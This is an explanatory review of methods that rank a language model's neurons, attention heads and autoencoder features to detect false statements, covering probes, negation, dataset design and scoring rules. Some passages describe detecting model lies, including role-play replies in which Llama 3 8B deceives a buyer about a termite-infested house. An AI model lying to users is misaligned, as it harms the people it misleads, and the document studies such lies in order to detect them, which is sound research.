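# Detecting false statements by ranking a language model's internal features

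## What these methods rank, and what counts as a false statement

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes many intermediate numbers to make each prediction, and some researchers try to use those numbers to tell whether a statement is true. One family of methods scores each of the network's smallest parts by how differently that part responds to true and false statements, ranks the parts, and uses the top few to detect false statements.

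A language model that works from left to right does the same computation on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" until it reaches the last word. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, count 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. At the last word, some of these neurons will take a clearly higher value on one sentence than on the other. Most of these differences concern only France and Italy. A few neurons may show the same difference between "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Poland", or between true and false sentences about chemistry, and a ranking should put those neurons at the top.

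The practical aim is to catch wrong answers that read just like right ones. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) hope to predict from single neurons when a model is about to make something up, and to change its behaviour by turning those neurons down. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a detector to filter the model's answers, so that only those that pass reach the user.

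Detecting false statements requires looking inside the model for some questions but not others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that use only the model's output, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.80 to 0.94 for detectors that read internal activations. A model that repeats a misconception does so with high confidence, so its confidence doesn't help detect the error. On three ordinary question sets, the output-only methods did about as well (0.93 to 0.95) as the detectors that read activations (0.91 to 0.97).

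### Neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma 3 4B. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it, the stream after layer $i$ is

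$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. By the time the model has processed "Italy", attention has carried information about "Paris" into that position. Without it, the activations there could not reflect the mismatch between the two. Each attention block has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head has its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on, and its activation is a vector.

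The MLP handles one token at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. An *MLP neuron* is one of the numbers between the two multiplications, and its activation is its value just after the nonlinear function. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 MLP neurons in every layer.

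It makes sense to score these middle numbers rather than the coordinates of the residual stream because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that this makes a single neuron more likely to mean something. The stream's coordinates don't have this advantage. Arora and colleagues measured the difference by looking for the units in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They needed a hundred times fewer neurons than MLP outputs.

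Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*: a network with more concepts to represent than it has neurons spreads each concept over several of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to undo this. It is a second network, trained separately on the activations $x$ of the first. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the list, and training minimises

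$$\lVert x - \mathrm{dec}(f(x)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few entries in the list are nonzero for any given token. Each entry is an *autoencoder feature*, and according to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), these often correspond to things a person can name, such as a grammatical structure. The extra training may not help much. Using a better method of measuring each unit's contribution, Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the verb agreement.

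A *feature*, in what follows, is any unit that a researcher can score by itself: a neuron, a head or an autoencoder feature.

### Probes, and the case for ranking

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The weights can be fitted, for example by logistic regression, or computed by subtraction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) subtracts the average activation vector over false statements from the average over true ones and uses the difference as the weights. A probe that uses the whole activation vector is a *dense probe*.

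Dense probes take little compute to train and usually outperform probes on sparse autoencoder features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared dense probes with probes on up to 128 autoencoder features across 113 classification tasks. The dense probes did better on average, including when training examples were few or some labels were wrong.

Ranking is useful partly because a person can inspect eight features but not thousands of weights. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", the eight highest-ranked features included one that responds to scientific equipment. Restricting the probe to the feature for living rooms improved its performance on test sentences in another language, although Kantamneni and colleagues add that simple baselines recovered many of the same insights. Gurnee and colleagues argue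 that a probe confined to a few neurons also has little capacity to memorise accidental patterns in its training data. Finally, an experimenter can switch off a short list of neurons to see whether the model's answers change.

Researchers score each feature separately, keep the top $k$, and fit a small probe to those. This is a shortcut, because the best pair of neurons need not consist of the two best single neurons. But Gemma 3 4B has about sixty billion pairs of neurons, and searching for the best set of $k$ quickly becomes infeasible as $k$ grows.

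### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It is misleading when one class is rare. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a detector that labels every answer correct has an accuracy of 0.9, even though it misses all 10 wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the share of right verdicts within each class, averaged over the two classes. This detector is right about 100% of the correct answers and 0% of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

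Both figures depend on the threshold used to separate true from false. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, because it is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, suppose a falsehood detector gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score true statements higher than false ones.

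Scores on different measures can't be compared directly. For example, nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, have an AUROC of 0.811 but a balanced accuracy of 0.712. The same paper reports a "gap" of +0.311 and calls it larger than the +0.149 in the original work by Gao and colleagues. These gaps aren't comparable, because the first is an AUROC minus 0.5, while the second is the accuracy of the chosen neurons minus the accuracy of the same number of random neurons.

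### A false sentence, a wrong answer, a guess and a lie

Papers in this field attach words like "untruthful", "hallucinated" and "dishonest" to labels that record quite different things.

In Marks and Tegmark's data, the model reads statements rather than making its own. The statements have forms such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and each label records whether the statement is true of the world. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements whose truth or falsity the models have very likely learned, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that the labels can stand in for what the model has learned. They can't do so for obscure facts, because a false statement is still labeled "false" but there is no reason to expect any neuron to reflect that label.

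Gao and colleagues have the model answer trivia questions and label each answer faithful or hallucinated according to whether it is factually correct. The resulting *hallucination neurons* predict that an answer is wrong, but a neuron could do this without responding to falsehood at all, for example by responding to how obscure the question is. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed design. Each prompt gives a question with one right and one wrong option, and the labels apply to these options rather than to the model's answers. The method keeps only questions that the model gets right, so the model's mistakes play no part in selecting the neurons that make it more likely to choose the right option.

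*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that a confident error and an admission of ignorance may both be scored as incorrect, although only the confident error gives the reader no warning. Cavus and colleagues ask every question ten times, keep the questions with ten right answers or none, and count an explicit refusal as incorrect, so ten refusals make a "hallucinated" example. Low certainty is not a reliable sign of error, because *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes answers that are wrong and highly certain even though the model can produce the right one. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is. Few datasets used for ranking make these distinctions, and a detector trained on a mixture of guesses and confident errors may have learned mainly to detect guessing.

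Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it. They define inaccuracy as having a false belief. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. To find it, they ask the same question three times in neutral terms and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Under this definition of lying, a model with a false belief can lie and happen to state the truth. Bao and colleagues instead treat lies as a kind of untruth.

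Labels of this last kind are hard to get because showing that a model lied requires first establishing what it believes, which *Did you lie?* (2026) calls a type of lie detection itself. Some earlier work relied on a simpler sign of lying, a probe that marks a statement as false while the model's output favours it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) classified these disagreements in GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). In most of them, either the probe or the model was unsure. Confident disagreements were common in only one of the three datasets.

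### Why a model would encode truth

A language model's activations carry a signal that separates true statements from false ones, which is odd because ordinary training on text never requires the model to sort them. The probe does not create this signal. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, every probe reached 1.0.

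Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason for a model to track whether statements are true. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat, so a model that has registered the first claim as false can better predict the second. As evidence, they use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weak because the labels record how an article presents an event, and a truthful article can report that a strike did not take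 place.

The toy model is the stronger part of the work. Each training example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$: a subject with an attribute, then another subject with another attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct; otherwise the generator picks both at random. A model that checks the first pair knows which case it is in. With many possible attributes, this saves it

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

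bits when it predicts $y'$. That is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$ and only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the rate in the main experiments.

One attention layer is enough to distinguish true pairs from false ones. For a subject such as Paris, the trained layer adds a component for the memorised attribute, France, and subtracts one for Paris. For an attribute, it adds a component for the matching subject and subtracts one for the attribute. These contributions largely cancel after "Paris, France" but not after "Paris, Italy", so the true pair leaves a shorter vector. Layer normalisation then rescales vectors to a standard length, which magnifies whatever else the short vector contains and makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair. The rescaling also makes truth readable by a linear probe. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separation exists in the toy model without it.

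The model learned in two phases. In a version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and all parameters trainable, it memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the memorised attribute as confidently after false pairs as after true ones. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to predict the memorised attribute with less confidence after a false pair. A higher proportion of true examples in the data delayed the second phase, and with no false examples ($\rho = 1$) it never occurred. Small transformers trained on English sentences, one kind of fact at a time, went through the same two phases.

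The evidence for a full-sized model is indirect. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct completion of a statement a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The probability tended to rise again when Ravfogel and colleagues added the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11. The theory predicts both effects, but any model that continues a pattern of wrong answers in its context would show the first, whatever the cause. The researchers think their mechanism is probably one of several.

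The account also leaves open whether a handful of neurons can replace a dense probe. The toy model has no MLP, and truth in it is a direction across the whole vector, which is a reason to expect dense probes to work. The toy model treats as "true" whichever attribute the training data most often pair with a subject, so a misconception repeated often enough counts as true.

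## Choosing the true and false statements

The features that rank highest are those that best separate the true statements from the false ones, even if they respond to something other than truth. If the false statements are longer, use rarer words or deal more often with chemistry, features that respond to those differences will also score well, and their scores won't distinguish them from a feature that responds to falsehood.

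Minimal pairs remove many of these differences. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" have the same topic, grammar and length, but they still name different countries. Adding "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" balances this, because each country then appears in one true sentence and one false one. However, only the true sentences match a city with its own country, and a feature could respond to that match regardless of what the sentence says about them.

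### Six topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables. A true statement paired an item with one of its own properties ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one took the property from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and dropped 48 that an annotator had questioned.

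They trained a small neural network on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising which city goes with which country. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two models from Meta. The same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54%. A high score for BERT would have suggested that the wording gave the answer away.

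Nearly all of these statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the three layers they tried, accuracy was 81% to 83% on affirmative scientific facts but 37% to 41% on negated ones, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. When they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifiers had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones.

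The probe classifies 37% of negated statements correctly. A probe with no information about them would be right half the time, so this one tends to get them backwards. The table shows a possible reason.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Italy. | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Italy. | yes | no |

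The affirmative sentences alone can't distinguish a feature that responds to truth from one that responds to a match, because both give the same answers. The matching feature gives the wrong answer on every negated sentence.

### Separating truth from matching

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found both signals in the same activations. They describe each as a direction, which is a list of weights with one weight for every coordinate of the activation vector. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it runs the opposite way. Their model of the activation vector for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ is

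$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation in the dataset, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for an affirmative dataset and $-1$ for a negated one. The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ in exactly the table rows where the city and country match, so for statements of this form, $t_P$ encodes whether the city and country match.

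Ordinary least squares gives both directions. With equal numbers of true and false statements in each polarity, the solution is simple. Let $d_A$ be half the difference between the average activations on true and on false affirmative statements, and $d_N$ the same quantity for negated statements. Then

$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{2}.$$

The same arithmetic works for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on true affirmative statements and 0.3 on false ones, but 0.4 on true negated statements and 0.8 on false ones. Then $d_A$ is 0.3 and $d_N$ is $-0.2$, so its general truth component is 0.05 and its matching component is 0.25. In a ranking based only on affirmative statements, this neuron would score 0.3, six times its general truth component.

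Bürger and colleagues started with 3,167 affirmative statements on six topics and negated each by inserting "not". Almost half were about cities, so they trained on an equal number from each topic. They read the residual stream of Llama 3 8B at the full stop that ends each statement, in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. When they left one topic out of training, $t_G$ classified that topic's affirmative and negated statements well, while $t_P$ did well on the affirmative ones but got nearly all the negated ones wrong.

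Their detector, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), takes four steps:

1. Estimate $t_G$ from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a logistic regression that tells negated statements from affirmative ones, and keep its weights as a polarity direction.
3. Project each activation vector onto both directions, and multiply the projection onto $t_G$ by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
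4. Fit a second logistic regression to the resulting two numbers.

The polarity direction lets the detector use a slightly different threshold for statements that contain "not". Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression on the whole vector and with Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), which uses unlabeled pairs of statements with opposite truth values to find a direction.

| Accuracy on | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
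|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, plain logistic regression did as well as TTPD. Both were trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements, so on this test the choice of statements mattered more than the method. The role-play result is the most striking, but it rests on only 104 replies by Llama 3 8B, 49 of them lies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with termites. In the abstract of a later version, Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on these replies and add Mistral-7B to the models with the same two directions.

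Other kinds of sentence may need more than two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer worked on other kinds of statement. Adding statements with "and" to its training data restored some of its accuracy on "and" and "or" statements. The extra structure was small, as no third component stood out in a principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions that account for most of the variation.

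The balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ also changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked negated statements correctly too. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had used in Llama 3 8B, each explained about 0.33, and after that $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

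Using only affirmative statements is a bigger problem for rankings than for probes. A probe reads one layer, and its designer can pick a late enough one. A ranking of all the neurons in a model compares early layers with late ones, so early neurons that respond to a match can rank near the top.

### Probable wording, topic and length

People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Italy", so in a simple set the true statements usually have the more familiar wording. A feature that responds to surprising text could then look like one that responds to falsehood. Popular misconceptions reverse the pattern. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". Their classifier gave the flat-earth sentence a 3% chance of being true and the round-earth sentence a 62% chance, so it was using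 more than the probability of the text.

Sentences that make no sense can be probable too. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 among them, did worse than chance at preferring unlikely sentences to impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Examples like these help with the remedy, which is to include false statements with familiar wording and true ones with unfamiliar wording. A researcher can then check the balance with perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable a model finds a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$:

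$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

If perplexity alone separates the true statements from the false ones nearly as well as the selected features do, the features may reflect only perplexity.

Unfamiliar wording also weakens the truth signal itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the statements in four datasets with typos, added punctuation, negation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a fall in AUROC has to mean that the activations on true and false statements had become harder to separate, not that the probe had seen only tidy text. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for all three methods they tried, and it fell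 as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in all ten models, and it persisted even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

Some of that decline may come from damage to the statements, since a typo in a city's name can remove the fact as well as make the sentence less fluent. But the decline suggests that accuracy on short, clean sentences is close to a best case, and that a detector for everyday text needs to be tested on some untidy statements.

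Topic can mislead the ranking in a similar way. If 70% of the city statements are true but only 30% of the animal statements are, a feature for cities looks like a feature for truth. Taking equal numbers of true and false statements from each topic prevents this, but it doesn't remove features that track truth within only one topic. Such features exist, since true and false city statements were still linearly separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$. Subtracting each topic's average activation before scoring, giving every topic the same weight and keeping whole topics back for testing all make such features less likely to be ranked highly and kept.

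Length affects both probability and activations. The probability of a sentence is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks as the sentence grows. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, "Humans don't need water" is about 400,000 times more probable than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens. For activations, Bürger and colleagues found that the squared projection onto $t_G$ gets smaller in longer statements, so TTPD multiplies by the square root of the token count. They call for a more thorough treatment of length in long texts. A simpler solution is to give both members of a minimal pair the same number of tokens. The researcher has to count tokens rather than words, since a model may encode "France" as one token and split a rarer country name into three.

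Statements that require several steps are harder to match for length. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained and tested on these had an AUROC of 0.82, well below the near-perfect score on single facts, although the individual facts were of the same kind. These sentences are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length.

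### Facts the model doesn't have

A model may not have learned whether an obscure statement, such as "The city of Bissau is in Congo", is true or false, even if the dataset labels it "false". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) identify three flawed assumptions in earlier work. One is that human labels reflect what the model has learned. Another is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, which leaves no place for statements that the model can't classify as true or false. They also question reading only the last token, because the model may not carry the signal from an earlier word, such as "France", to the full stop.

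Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three classes instead of two. If $K$ is the information that the model has retained from training, a statement $\phi$ is true for the model when $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches some threshold, false when $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ does, and *neither* when both fall short. Nobody can look up $K$, so for the third class they invented names that occur neither in the world nor in fiction, and used them to write statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". About 6,250 of their roughly 22,650 statements are of this kind. The rest are true and false statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half of all the statements contain "not".

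The sAwMIL probe examines every token. For each of the three classes, it first fits a linear classifier, assuming that at least one token in a statement of that class carries the signal. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia") and fits a second classifier to separate them from all other tokens. A final step turns the three outputs into probabilities.

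Across sixteen open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-class probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence, even when they had an option to abstain. sAwMIL did better, both on the subject it was trained on and on new ones. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, on a scale where two vectors on one axis score 1 and two perpendicular vectors of equal length score 2.

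The third class helps separate two explanations for a feature's high rank that the other two classes can't separate. A feature that is more active on false statements than on true ones might be responding to a contradiction with what the model has learned, or merely to the absence of support. If it is just as active on the Staakess sentence, absence of support is the better explanation. However, an invented name is also an unfamiliar string of letters, and the feature might be responding to that instead. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves want such statements checked against natural examples of facts a model hasn't learned.

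Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same three subjects and sixteen models to measure how much such invented statements affect a probe's verdicts when they are mislabelled. They also included statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, the home of a cartoon character, in the Pacific Ocean. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one group as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted the verdicts that changed. Relabelling the invented statements changed 4.8% of verdicts about cities, 12.2% about medicines and 40.6% about words. Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2%.

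The difference between subjects is partly due to the proportion of invented statements. The word-meaning set has about 3,500 invented statements and 2,470 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was invented. In the city set, the invented statements were the minority. But proportion doesn't explain why fictional statements did so little harm, because the word-meaning set has almost as many of them as true statements. Distance is a better explanation. Dies and colleagues found that the activations for fictional statements lay far from those for true statements, whereas those for invented statements lay nearly as close as those for false ones. A linear boundary can include a distant cluster without much effect on how it separates the rest.

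Obscure facts in a real dataset probably behave more like the invented statements than the fictional ones, so they are worth screening out. The obvious way is to ask the model about each fact first and keep only those it consistently gets right. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) go further and build a separate true–false set for each model from question-answering collections.

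### False and impossible statements

Some false statements could have been true, such as "Paris is in Italy", while others are impossible, such as "A triangle has four sides". Many datasets mix the two kinds under one label, though some evidence suggests that models encode them differently. An exploratory experiment on Gemma 3 4B in August 2026 covered fifteen topics, each in five versions: a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a sentence that makes no sense and an impossibility. A linear truth probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating impossible statements from true ones, but only 0.20 for separating impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods. If both figures follow the same convention, the probe usually scored the impossible statement as less false than the ordinary falsehood.

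A second probe, trained to recognise impossibility, perfectly separated impossible statements from ordinary false ones on topics it hadn't seen. Autoencoder features that responded to impossible statements also responded to senseless statements, but rarely to ordinary false ones. These results come from fifteen topics and one small model, which is weak evidence for a general claim, and the perfect score in particular may not hold in a larger test.

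*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes a direction that runs from improbable to impossible events. Sentences' positions along it correlated with people's ratings of how likely the event seemed, how easy it was to imagine, whether the sentence made sense and even whether it was grammatical. Features chosen with impossible statements as the false examples may therefore detect odd sentences. Somebody who wants to catch wrong dates or cities should leave impossible statements out of the selection, then test whether the top features respond to them.

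### Statements the model reads and statements it writes

Researchers usually select features while the model reads statements that somebody else wrote, but the detector is meant for checking what the model itself writes. To test whether this matters, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write the next one, and collected 245 factual statements this way. Three people judged 48.6% of them to be true. The layer that had worked best on the original topics, with 71% accuracy, reached 60% on the model's statements, and the best layer for these statements reached 64%.

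Part of the problem was the classifier's threshold, which led it to call about 70% of the model's statements true. This may be because the model's statements were all plausible, while many false statements in the training set used a value from a random row of a table. One of these says that the whale has a long snout for eating termites. After Azaria and Mitchell set a new threshold using 30% of the model's statements, accuracy on the rest rose to 71% at the best layer. The labels were also less clear-cut. For example, the judges marked the statement that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day as false, although it is true in winter.

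More plausible false statements should narrow the gap, but plausibility doesn't fully explain it. Servedio and colleagues tested two open models on false statements sampled from tables to sound believable. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and detectors still had difficulty with text a model had written. The only dependable check is therefore to test a detector on the model's own sentences.

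The prompt around each statement also matters. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts about cities, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those of probes trained on bare statements. Features selected on bare statements may therefore be the wrong ones for a model that has been asked to check a claim, and vice versa. Using the same prompt for selecting features and for detecting false statements avoids this problem.

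### A specification

A usable set can start from pairs of facts of the same kind, such as Paris with France and Rome with Italy. Combining both cities with both countries, with and without "not", gives eight sentences, of which four are true and four false. In this block the city doesn't predict the label, and neither does the country or the word "not". No two of them together predict it either, so a feature that responds only to a match between city and country gains nothing. The other requirements concern how to collect the blocks and what to set beside them:

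- The same number of blocks from each of several topics, with at least one whole topic kept back for testing.
- Names with the same number of tokens within a block, one fixed prompt, and a full stop at the end of every sentence. The researcher decides in advance which token to read.
- Only facts that the model gets right each time it answers a neutral question about them. A new model needs a new check.
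- Two baselines that know nothing of the model's internal features: the AUROC of perplexity alone, and a classifier trained on sentence vectors from a weaker model.
- Separate groups of invented, fictional and impossible statements, for examining the top features after selection.
- A test set of sentences that the model wrote itself, with labels from people and a further portion for setting the threshold.

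Checking whether the model can answer each question removes the questions it is most likely to get wrong, which are the ones a detector is needed for. A high score on the remaining statements shows that the selected features distinguish true statements from false ones when the model has learned the relevant facts. Testing whether the features also detect the model's mistakes requires sentences that the model wrote itself.

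## Scoring the features and turning the ranking into a verdict

The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activation of every feature at one chosen token. This gives a table with a row for each statement and a column for each feature. A scoring rule reduces each column to one number, and sorting those numbers gives the ranking. Different rules can rank the same features very differently.

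### Scoring rules

Let $a_j(s)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on statement $s$, and let $\bar a_j^{\,T}$ and $\bar a_j^{\,F}$ be its averages over the true and the false statements. The simplest score is the *difference in means*:

$$\Delta_j = \bar a_j^{\,T} - \bar a_j^{\,F}.$$

A strongly negative score is as useful as a strongly positive one, so researchers usually rank by absolute value. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranks neurons by the absolute difference in mean activation between classes, which requires no training. The signed differences for each coordinate of the residual stream are the weights of Marks and Tegmark's probe.

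This rule favors features with large activations. If one feature ranges from 0 to 500 and another from 0 to 1, the first can easily have the larger difference by chance. A single odd statement can also produce a high score, as *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) points out for neurons that respond to harmful prompts. Suppose a feature is 0 on 100 false statements and on 99 of 100 true ones, but 200 on the last. Its difference in means is 2.0, although it can't separate true from false among the other 199 statements.

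Dividing by the typical spread within each class corrects for both problems. The result is *Cohen's d*. For classes of equal size,

$$d_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{s_j}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}_T(a_j) + \mathrm{var}_F(a_j)\big)} .$$

The feature with the single reading of 200 has a $d$ of only 0.14. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) lists conventions by which a value below 0.2 is small, about 0.5 is medium and above 0.8 is large. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) ranks autoencoder features by the t-statistic. With $n$ true and $n$ false statements, the t-statistic equals $d_j\sqrt{n/2}$, so both measures rank the features in the same order.

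AUROC can also serve as a score for a single feature, with the activation in place of a detector's score and ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_j = \frac{1}{n_T n_F}\sum_{s \in T}\sum_{s' \in F}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a_j(s) > a_j(s')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[a_j(s) = a_j(s')]\Big).$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so neither their scale nor an extreme value has much effect. A feature with an AUROC of 0.1 is as good as one with 0.9, because the researcher can reverse its sign. If the activations in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is a fixed function of $d$, and a $d$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. Rankings by AUROC and by $d$ often agree in practice too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked autoencoder features both ways to find reasoning rather than truth, and the top hundred had similar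 properties under either ranking.

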